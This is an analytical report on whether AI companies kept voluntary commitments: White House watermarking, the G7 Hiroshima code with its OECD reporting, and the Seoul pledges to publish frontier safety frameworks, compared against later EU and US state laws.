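Adobe was a leader in this area and had to change nothing for its images. Microsoft had helped create the standard and had announced a product that used it two months before signing, so the clause mostly restated its existing plans. Google launched SynthID less than six weeks after the signing, so its engineers must have been working on it well before the signing, although the White House had been negotiating with the companies since May.

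Even so, the clause was a new demand for several companies, because plans and research papers don't put labels on media. OpenAI already marked its images with coloured squares, but users could crop them out, and the White House text requires a "robust" mechanism. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI therefore all had to add something new to their products, but only in systems introduced after the company had finished developing its watermark. In 2023, DeepLearning.AI rightly singled out watermarking as harder than the other items on the list.

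All four companies introduced or announced a label within seven months, which was faster progress than on most of the other commitments. The promise may have contributed, but the companies also had other reasons to act. Many countries were holding elections in 2024, and OpenAI announced its plan to adopt C2PA in a January 2024 post about protecting them. A shared standard was also available by then, which made labeling cheaper for companies that joined late.

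### Why the 92% score for labels is misleading

Wang and colleagues gave the labelling commitment an average score of 92.2%, by far the highest of the eight commitments. Fourteen companies received full marks, but eight of them had nothing to label because they had no image or audio models. Those eight were Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI.

The study scored sixteen companies on four indicators and awarded 59 of 64 possible points. The eight companies without relevant models received 32 of those 59 points, more than half. The other eight earned 27 of their 32 points, or 84.4%. (The study reports 83.9%, and its published scores do not explain the small difference.) Apple lost four of the five missing points, and Stability AI lost the other, for audio. Apple signed much later than the others, so it had less time.

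Without the automatic passes, the score is 84%, which is still the best record of any commitment. A more serious limitation is that the score measures whether a company had a labelling system and a tool to recognise its own output, not how often the labels survived once people copied, cropped and reposted the content. Six of the eight companies sat on C2PA's steering committee, and much of their work relied on records that a screenshot removes. A company could therefore earn full marks even if many of its images circulated online without a readable label.

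### Text and the laws that followed

Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the White House clause left out text for technical or political reasons. Text is harder to watermark than images. Software can hide a pattern in a picture by slightly changing some of its millions of pixels without anyone noticing, but a short paragraph offers few choices of words, and rephrasing it can destroy the pattern.

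Text could be marked too, however. In May 2024 Google extended SynthID to text from its Gemini assistant, though it had never promised the White House to do so. This suggests that Google had its own reasons to develop watermarks and might have labelled its images without a promise too.

Lawmakers have since made some labels compulsory. California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, closely resembles the White House clause. It requires large providers to mark AI-made images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting their own content, and like the clause, it leaves out text. The European Union's AI Act, adopted the same year, requires machine-readable marks on text as well as on images, video and audio. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also cover text, and they require both visible labels and markers hidden in the file.

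## What the Hiroshima code added and what companies reported to the OECD

Much of the Hiroshima code restates, in weaker terms, what seven companies had already agreed to in the White House commitments of July 2023. The code also asks companies to do four things that those commitments omitted or covered more narrowly: monitor for misuse after a model's release, publish risk-management policies, work on international technical standards, and protect personal data and copyright. Since 2025, companies have also been able to describe how they follow the code in reports that the OECD publishes, and the White House commitments have no equivalent.

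### Four additions and the laws that already applied

| Action in the code | What organisations are to do | Wording | Law in G7 countries, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Monitor for misuse and incidents after release, and respond to them | "should", "as and when appropriate" | No general duty |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies on AI governance, risk and privacy | "should", "are expected to" | Privacy notices only |
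| 10 | Help develop and use international technical standards | "are encouraged to" | No general duty |
| 11 | Manage data quality, protect personal data and copyright | "are encouraged to" | Largely required, but unsettled for training data |

The action on personal data and copyright could change the least. It encouraged companies to take "appropriate measures", which could add little to the privacy laws that already applied outside the United States. In France, Germany and Italy, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricted how companies collected and used personal data, and Britain had kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU. Japan and Canada had national privacy laws. The United States had no general federal privacy law, only state laws and federal rules for particular sectors. In spring 2023, an order from Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to withdraw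 ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, until the company gave users more information and more control over their data.

All seven countries also protected copyright, but they differed on whether a developer could train a model on protected work without permission. Japan broadly allowed it, the EU allowed it unless the owner had opted out, and American courts had not yet decided. The G7 encouraged "appropriate safeguards" for intellectual property without taking a side, and added that organisations should comply with the law. A developer that thought its training was lawful therefore had no reason to change it.

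Monitoring after release could have been a bigger change. The GDPR required companies to report many leaks of personal data, and since August 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act had required the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce certain risks to society. The Act could cover an AI assistant built into Bing, but not ChatGPT. No G7 country had a general law that required developers to check whether people were misusing their models, for example to write malware.

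The laws on personal data also covered only a small part of the action on risk policies. They required a company to tell people how it used their data, but not to publish how it managed the wider risks of its models. The EU later made some of the code's additions compulsory. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, and those with the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

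### What companies were doing when the code appeared

On 27 October 2023, three days before the G7 published the code, the British government released the safety policies it had requested from seven companies ahead of the Bletchley summit. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same seven that had signed in Washington in July. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas it had asked about, including monitoring misuse, controlling training data and managing risk as models become more capable, so the replies cover much of what the G7 was about to add. Copyright and technical standards were not among the nine.

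On the same day, the government published 42 practices that it thought frontier developers should follow. In *AI Safety Policies*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues checked the replies against that list. Fifteen researchers, with backgrounds including AI safety, regulation and forecasting, gave each company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet, so the maximum was 84 points. At least two people assigned or checked every score. The researchers did not score Inflection.

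| Company | Score | Comments relevant to the code's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Only company with a published policy on scaling up its models; little on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Risk policy still in preparation; staff had to request approval to use data for research |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished risk policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Risk policy not yet published |
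| Amazon | 58% | Short reply that did not mention risk management |
| Meta | 48% | Lost points mainly on security and on monitoring misuse |

A "maybe" earned half marks, so these percentages don't show what share of the practices a company followed. Anthropic's 82% corresponds to 69 points, which it could have earned by fully meeting anywhere from 27 to 34 of the 42 practices. The scores also depended on how well a company wrote its reply. Anthropic, for example, lost points on training data mainly because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about its users' data.

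A high score also doesn't mean that a policy was good enough. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, said in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that none of the policies was "close to adequate" and that the government should have asked for independent risk assessments. The replies are still useful as a baseline, which only has to record what companies did, good or bad.

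The code's clause on misuse mostly wrote down what companies already did with models they ran on their own servers. According to Anthropic's account of its biology tests, its public product had monitoring and enforcement tools by July 2023. Meta, however, published its models' weights, and a developer can't monitor what people do with a copy they have downloaded. The clause could have been a new demand for Meta, but the words "as and when appropriate" allowed the company to argue that such monitoring did not suit published models. None of the six companies met the British practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse, and the code does not mention withdrawal.

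The code asks companies to publish a risk policy, but a general account of how a company governs AI would probably satisfy it. Google had published its AI principles in 2018, and Microsoft had published its Responsible AI Standard in 2022. The British government wanted something much more specific, a policy on what a company would do as its models became more dangerous, and only Anthropic had published one before the code. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, less than two months after the code, but had begun work on it before the code appeared.

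There is less evidence on the other two additions, which concern standards and training data. Microsoft had co-founded the C2PA standard for labelling media in 2021, so contributing to standards was not new to it. None of the six companies invited outsiders to examine its training data, but the code did not ask them to.

### Who designed the OECD's questionnaire and who answered it

The code did not require anyone to report on how they followed it. In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring organisations that chose to apply the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) that summer and launched it in February 2025. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) names 17 organisations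 that helped shape the questionnaire, including Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. As with the White House commitments, companies had a say in what they would be asked, although the group also included outsiders such as SaferAI, a French non-profit.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, each matched to actions in the code. The questions cover, for example, how an organisation tests a model before it leaves development, how it protects copyright, and whether it trains staff in its risk procedures. Only one question calls for a simple yes or no. Organisations can answer the rest at any length, and they can mark a question as not applicable.

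Thirteen companies promised to file a report when the OECD launched its framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The OECD had published reports from twelve of them by the end of April 2025, and it published Amazon's at the end of October. It lists 25 reports from 2025 in all.

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports and counted nine organisations from Japan, seven from the United States and eight from elsewhere. Three had fewer than ten employees, and one was Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems, but the OECD also accepts reports from organisations that only use AI. The table shows what some of the better-known developers did.

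| Developer | Helped shape the questionnaire | Report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | October, 23 pages |
| Anthropic | Yes | April, 10 pages |
| Google | Yes | April, 28 pages |
| Inflection | No | None |
| Meta | Yes | None |
| Microsoft | Yes | April, 60 pages |
| Mistral | Yes | None |
| OpenAI | Yes | April, 30 pages |
| xAI | No | None |

Meta and Mistral therefore helped design questions that they did not answer. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations had filed reports. Inflection wrote in 2023 that it supported all eleven of the code's actions, but it did not report on them.

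In 2025 an organisation could file a report only if its country belonged to the OECD or to a related partnership on AI, or had adopted the OECD's AI principles. This rule excluded organisations from the United Arab Emirates, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, two of the companies that had signed at Seoul.

### What the first reports contained

Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in September 2025. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that triggered extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools, and mainly larger firms were trying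 them out. Companies that sold to other businesses disclosed information mostly through contracts, which the public does not see.

When it announced the analysis, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports can't support so firm a statement, because the OECD does not check what organisations submit and warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The analysis is better evidence of what companies wanted to say about themselves than of what they did.

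Bogen and colleagues were more critical, finding most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. Thirteen of the 24 reports covered the whole company, ten combined company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models, which made them hard to compare. The problem was partly the wording of the questions, many of which a company could answer by confirming that it did something without explaining how. But large developers under heavy public scrutiny, which had the most to report and the staff to report it, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to their own published documents.

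In an extreme case, 36 of the 39 answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refer readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a website where it already described its practices. This saved Anthropic from writing everything twice, and the information may well be there. However, Anthropic can edit the website at any time, so these answers do not preserve a record of what the company was doing in April 2025.

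### Looking for practices that began because of the code

Suppose two companies each have a programme to detect insider threats, but one started it in 2020 and the other in November 2023 because of the code. Both will truthfully answer yes when asked whether they have such a programme. None of the OECD's 39 questions is about when or why a practice began, so readers can learn the difference from a report only if a company volunteers it.

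Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, do not seem to have adopted any practice because of the code. Anthropic does not credit the code with any practice in its report. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is three times as long, but OpenAI does not credit the code in its answers on testing, misuse, security, privacy, copyright and standards either. On copyright, for instance, OpenAI describes filtering out websites that host pirated material and letting website owners keep their content out of training. It introduced the opt-out in August 2023, more than two months before the G7 published the code.

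OpenAI also describes publishing accounts of how it detected and stopped malicious users, including groups linked to governments. It began publishing these in February 2024, after the Hiroshima code was released, so in this case the code could have influenced the company. But OpenAI's report gives no reason for the change, and a company has plenty of other reasons to show that it is stopping malicious users.

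When filers did explain what shaped how they governed AI, many emphasised EU legislation, according to the OECD analysis reported by Hersey (2025) in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*. One would expect this if companies respond more to rules with penalties than to encouragement. It also makes it harder to estimate what the commitments added, because the EU was negotiating and then introducing its AI Act during the same period.

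Answering the OECD's questions might have changed a company even if the code had not. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, came closest to saying so. Naohiro Furukawa, who had been solely responsible for AI governance there since 2020, spoke at a University of Tokyo event in November 2025. Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) reports that some of the questions led him to recognise "aspects he had previously overlooked". This is credible because admitting to gaps does the company no obvious good. But the account of the talk does not describe a change in what ABEJA did.

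Other filers described similar benefits. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and promised them anonymity. Many said that preparing the report had made departments talk to one another and had built a shared understanding of who was responsible for what. Participants told the OECD much the same. These are changes in how staff worked together, though they might eventually lead to better testing or security. Most of the people describing them had written the reports themselves.

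Bogen and colleagues surveyed filers on whether completing the questionnaire had helped bring about changes to internal policies, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the options. The survey received 110 responses, many from people who had never filed a report, but they did not publish a count of the answers to this question. They recommended that companies explain how their governance had changed over time and whether the reporting had contributed. That would be an easy improvement, though companies would have an incentive to overstate how much the reporting had helped.

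### Whether reporting was itself the new demand

The best argument that the Hiroshima process added something new is that its main demand was the report. Before 2025, there was no G7-wide form for developers to describe their governance, security, data protection and research under common headings. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article on the Tokyo interviews, argues that the process leads companies to "disclose in ways they might not have previously considered". Some of Ema and colleagues' interviewees had mostly rearranged public information, but others had to gather new data and prepare further documents, so for them reporting was clearly a new task. Several Japanese companies found it hard even to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed.

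OpenAI's answer on insider threats shows that the questionnaire could also get a leading company to disclose facts. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of an insider-threat programme at OpenAI by the end of 2024. In its April 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it had a dedicated insider-threat team and limited access to unreleased weights to people whose roles required it. This disclosure appears to have been new, although the company may have had the team for years and nobody outside can confirm how well it works.

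Voluntary reporting is limited because a company chooses what to describe. It can write at length about a strong testing programme and give two sentences on weak security, or it can decline to file. The developers with the weakest public records often filed nothing. Meta, Mistral and xAI all scored below average in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and none of them filed a report that year. Voluntary reporting is therefore least likely to bind the companies that would have to change the most.

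Participants also resisted attempts to make the reports easier to judge. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking to filers in Tokyo in June 2025, some objected strongly. They feared that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part, and the OECD's summary of the first round adds that rankings could penalise honesty. The concern about honesty has some merit, since a company that admits a gap would score lower than one that hides it. But without any comparison, a company gets the same public credit for a vague report as for a detailed one. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies may oppose closer comparison because it would expose their weaknesses.

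The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026, with a simpler format and different questions for developers and for organisations that use AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. By the end of November the OECD listed 35 reports from 2026, but only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged had filed one. Mistral had pledged but not filed. Meta and xAI were still absent, while Cohere filed for the first time.

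Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both years, so readers can compare each company's answers. But the OECD changed the questions in between, so some differences may come from the new questions rather than from changes in what the companies do.

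## Which companies published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check than anything in the White House or Hiroshima texts, because anyone can see whether a company had published one when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. People could reasonably disagree only about which documents count, because the framework had to be "focused on severe risks", in the wording of AGORA's copy.

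### Three companies already had one

Three of the sixteen original signatories had already published a safety framework when they signed on 21 May 2024. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from these three documents. The commitment to publish a framework therefore codified what these three companies already did and was new for the other thirteen.

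Google was only just among the companies that had already published a framework when they signed. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, announced its framework four days before the signing. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that the company would discuss it at the Seoul summit the next week. A week before signing, Google faced the same demand as Amazon or Meta. An approaching summit can change what companies have already done by the time they sign, because a company that knows what governments are about to ask for can do it beforehand.

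Google would probably have published a framework eventually without Seoul. In October 2023 it told the British government that it was preparing a risk policy, and Albergotti reported that its researchers had worked for more than a year on early warnings of dangerous abilities. The summit may have affected when Google published its framework more than whether it did. In *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum hoped that the company had been "rushing to get something out" before Seoul and would add detail later. That was a guess, but Dragan and colleagues called the framework exploratory and expected to implement it fully only by early 2025.

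They also wrote that it followed the approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for such policies before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. So the series of summits may have influenced Google even if the Seoul promise came too late to do so.

### Who published, and when

The table covers all twenty signatories, including the four that joined on 7 February 2025.

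| Company | Signed | First framework | Met the February 2025 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | Yes, before signing |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | Yes, before signing |
| Google | May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Yes, before signing |
| Naver | May 2024 | 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | May 2024 | Early February 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | May 2024 | About 6 February 2025 | Probably |
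| Amazon | May 2024 | About 9 February 2025 | Probably |
| Cohere | May 2024 | February 2025 | Probably |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | By 19 February 2025 | Probably |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft, 10 February 2025; full version, 20 August 2025 | Draft only |
| IBM | May 2024 | None; a summary of its existing governance | No |
| Samsung | May 2024 | None; a framework for AI on its devices | No |
| Inflection | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | No |
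| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | No |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None by June 2026 | No |
| Zhipu | May 2024 | None by June 2026 | No |
| Magic | February 2025 | July 2024 | Yes, before signing |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Not established |
| 01.ai | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | No |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | No |

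METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that twelve frameworks were public by March 2025, and the files it links to help narrow down when some were published. Amazon's file name contains the dates 7 and 9 February, and Cohere's contains only the month. The address of G42's file appears to include a timestamp for 6 February. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's framework to 2024. Microsoft's was almost certainly out by 19 February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, announced a report criticising the company's risk thresholds.

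Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework when they signed, seven later published one: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. This count follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the published documents. METR leaves out IBM and Samsung, although both published something in response to Seoul. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

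METR counts both xAI and Cohere, which is a little generous. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. Cohere's framework deals with dangers to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, and METR notes that it doesn't focus solely on catastrophic risk. It might not meet a strict reading of "severe risks". Without xAI and Cohere, five of the thirteen published on time.

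The Midas Project checked whether each company had fulfilled every component of the promise, a stricter test, and found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not. Its press release, reproduced in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Meta among the ten even though Meta had published a framework. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the six that passed, only three of the other thirteen had done everything they promised. METR's looser count is the better measure of whether the promise prompted companies to write frameworks, since a promise can lead a company to publish a poor one.

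Other summaries overstate Seoul's effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) opens by stating that twelve companies published frameworks "following" the Seoul summit. Three of those frameworks came out before the summit. A fourth, from the Californian start-up Magic, came out in July 2024, seven months before Magic signed the commitments. The commitments can have led to at most the other eight, which are the seven already named and Nvidia's.

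### The companies that published nothing

Several companies that had praised the idea of a safety framework did not publish one. The UK government's May 2024 announcement quoted Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman as looking forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the French summit. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, called it imperative to prioritize robust safety measures. Neither company had published a framework by the end of 2025.

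Inflection had an obvious reason for not publishing a framework. Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, so it may no longer have been trying to build frontier models when it signed. IBM, Samsung and some of the others could also argue that they needed no framework because they had no frontier models, though a company behind the frontier can still describe what it would do if its models caught up. METR has written a sample framework for such companies, which would have reduced the work.

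Four companies joined in February 2025, which left them little time to publish a framework before the summit. Three of them, 01.ai, MiniMax and Nvidia, signed three days before it opened. Nvidia had published a framework by March, but the two Chinese companies still had none in December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to keep the promise, including all three from China.

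More recent evidence covers only two of the eight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine large developers, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had published no framework by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

So the demand went beyond the minimum that every company would meet. Six of the thirteen companies that had to do something new didn't do it, even though they only had to write a document and could choose most of its contents.

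### The rush before Paris

Most of the new frameworks came out within days of the deadline. In September 2024, four months after Seoul, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. None of these was among the thirteen companies for which the promise was new. The paper either came out before Naver's framework or missed it. There were twelve frameworks by March 2025, and still twelve when METR updated its comparison in December 2025.

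Companies therefore published eight frameworks in roughly the six months around the deadline and none in the nine months after it. At least four of the seven new frameworks appeared in the eight days from 3 to 10 February. Meta published in the same week as Google's update, G42's and Amazon's files are dated 6 and 9 February, and xAI's draft is dated the opening day of the summit. If the seven companies had published at random times in the 265 days between the signing and the summit, an eight-day period would have included about 0.2 new frameworks on average.

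Google already had a framework, but it also timed an update to the summit, publishing the new version on 4 February. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described the update as coming ahead of the Paris meeting.

This timing is hard to explain without the promise, because companies working to their own schedules would be unlikely to all publish in the same week. But the promise might have affected only when companies published, not whether they did. A company with a nearly complete framework might have rushed it out for the summit, or held it back for a few weeks to get more attention there. In either case, the company would have published the framework anyway, and the promise would have changed the date by weeks or months.

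This is less likely for Amazon and Microsoft. Neither company's reply to the British government in October 2023 showed any sign that it was preparing its own framework, and both had one sixteen months later.

The xAI draft looks even more like a response to the deadline. xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", so the draft placed no limits on any model the company had or was building. Releasing such a document that day would have been odd unless xAI wanted to have something to show in Paris. The draft is good evidence that the promise led xAI to publish, but it does little to show that the promise changed how the company handled its models.

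### Laws that later required a framework

Since 2025, some developers have had to write a framework whether or not they promised to. Most of the rules requiring one come from the European Union and American states.

| Rule | Completed or signed | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | August 2025 | Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety and security framework |
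| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Large frontier developers publish a framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Nearly the same as California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers publish a framework and follow it |

The European code is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models can use it as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, though it is unclear what conduct would count.

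All twelve frameworks were public by March 2025, before any of these rules was final. A framework published before mid-2025 is much better evidence of Seoul's influence than a later one, because a company that first published in 2026 might have been obeying the law.

The European code is the more serious rival explanation, since companies can prepare for a law before it exists. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), written just before the Paris summit, noted that the code's second draft already asked companies to adopt a safety framework and make it available to the AI Office. Lawyers at Amazon or Microsoft would have read that draft, and it may have persuaded them that a framework was worth writing. But the draft gave companies no reason to publish in the second week of February, because it asked them to show their frameworks to a regulator, and the AI Act's duties for these models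 did not begin until August. Meta published its framework but later declined to sign the finished code.

California legislation is a weaker explanation for the early frameworks. When Google published its framework in May 2024, Albergotti noted that a bill before the state's legislature would require developers to assess the dangers of models before training them. He thought the framework might make it possible to comply. The bill could have encouraged Google, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024, more than four months before the rush. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year after the veto.

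xAI's later versions show how the likely cause changed over time. The company promised in February 2025 to update its draft within three months. It missed that date, 10 May, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The full version that xAI (2025) published on 20 August came more than three months late. By then the AI Act's duties had applied for almost three weeks, and xAI had a European reason to finish as well as an unkept promise.

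The laws are the obvious explanation for the next two versions. xAI (2025) dated a new "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, and its title closely resembles the law's term for the document, a "frontier AI framework". The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) cites the European code and borrows terms from it. Someone who read only the latest version could not tell that a summit had prompted the first.

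Other companies also revised their documents as legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for its duties under California and EU law, and Meta released a longer second version of its framework in April 2026. Some of the revisions also weakened earlier promises. If Mistral published its first framework now, the law would be at least as likely a reason as Seoul. Mistral has signed the European code, so it may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework.

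### Whether companies were copying one another

Companies may also have published frameworks because their competitors had. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted it before any government had secured a promise to do so. Magic published its own in July 2024 without having signed any such promise, although the Seoul summit two months earlier may have drawn its attention to the idea.

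Comparing the frameworks does little to show whether companies were imitating Anthropic, OpenAI and Google or keeping their Seoul promise. METR found that the later frameworks shared many components with those of the three leaders. For instance, nine of the twelve policies had thresholds for dangerous abilities. Companies would have produced similar documents either way, because the Seoul text was itself based on the leaders' frameworks.

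Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is a better predictor of which companies published a framework. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were the only members among the thirteen companies that needed one, and all three published. Of the ten companies outside the Forum, only Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI did. Belonging to a group in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks may have made it easier to write one, or more embarrassing not to. But the three members are also among the richest companies in the world, with large legal and policy departments, so their size could explain the difference just as well.

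Imitation alone was also slow. In the year after Anthropic published its policy, only three other companies on the September 2024 list published one. Eight more did so in about the next six months, most of them close to a date that governments had set. The most likely explanation is that they followed the leading companies' example and timed publication to meet the Seoul deadline. How many of the eight would have eventually published without the Seoul commitment is unknown, but it probably at least led most of them to publish sooner.

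### What companies that never signed did

Developers that never signed the Seoul commitments are the best guide to what companies would have done without them. Few are comparable to the signatories, because almost every leading developer outside China signed. The most useful cases are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers. The Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a safety framework by June 2026.

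Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, which signed at Seoul, had not published a framework by December 2025 either. Signing made no visible difference among these five Chinese companies.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among seventeen companies that signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed Chinese industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that these commitments strongly resemble the Seoul ones, including in their promises to red-team models for severe threats. Companies updated the pledge in July 2025, when five more Chinese developers signed. Under the new version, signatories should assess more thoroughly how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines".

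Zhang and colleagues describe the Chinese pledges as covering testing, monitoring and fixing problems, but mention no promise to publish a framework by a certain date. A company could therefore keep these pledges without publishing anything an outsider could look for, which makes them much harder to check than the Seoul commitments.

A company may take severe risks seriously without publishing a framework. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but hasn't published the results. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have also required security assessments before many public AI services are released, though these focus more on content and ordinary security than on catastrophes. A developer that already answers to a regulator may see little point in writing a separate policy for foreign readers. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI,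 a Beijing social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

Chinese companies also had an example to follow. In July 2025 the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed at Seoul, worked with Concordia AI to publish a full framework. It did so before Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, which had promised in writing to produce something similar. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and its developers meant other companies to adopt it.

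Outside China, the record looks better for Seoul. Every company on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made the White House promises but never signed the Seoul commitments, and none of them is on the list. But most of these six don't build general-purpose models near the frontier, so they make a poor comparison with Amazon or Meta. METR also built its list around the Seoul promise, so it may have been less likely to notice a framework from a company that had not signed. And a company may sign because it already has a framework, as Magic did.

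## What the safety frameworks promised and whether the promises held

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a weak framework, so the publication dates don't show how much the promise required. That depends on whether its central clauses went beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI had already written, and whether companies kept to them when doing so required sacrifices.

### What Seoul took from Anthropic and OpenAI

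The table sets the four central clauses beside the two companies' frameworks as they stood before May 2024.

| Seoul, May 2024 | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Compared with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards | Four risk levels in each of four categories | Copied, but names no dangers or levels |
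| Safeguards to keep risk below the thresholds | Lists of safeguards for the levels defined so far | Safeguards required, in less detail | Weaker than Anthropic's |
| No development or deployment if risk stays too high | Pause if safeguards are not ready before the next level | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", after safeguards | Copied |
| Input on thresholds from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate" | No such promise | Outside audits of test results, but no say over thresholds | New |

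The promise to halt was the most striking clause at Seoul, but Anthropic had made such a promise eight months earlier. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI's version scored each model's risk after safeguards and barred release or further work above a set score.

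Both companies had already made this clause's promise in writing, but it was untested because neither had yet built a model that its own policy required it to halt. Signing at Seoul in May 2024 therefore required no change from them, though it did add governments to those who could complain if they broke the promise.

Anthropic's policy was also more exact than the Seoul text. It required tests at least every three months and a sixfold buffer between the abilities tested for and those considered dangerous. The Seoul text sets no such numbers, so a company could have met its requirements with a looser policy than the one Anthropic already had.

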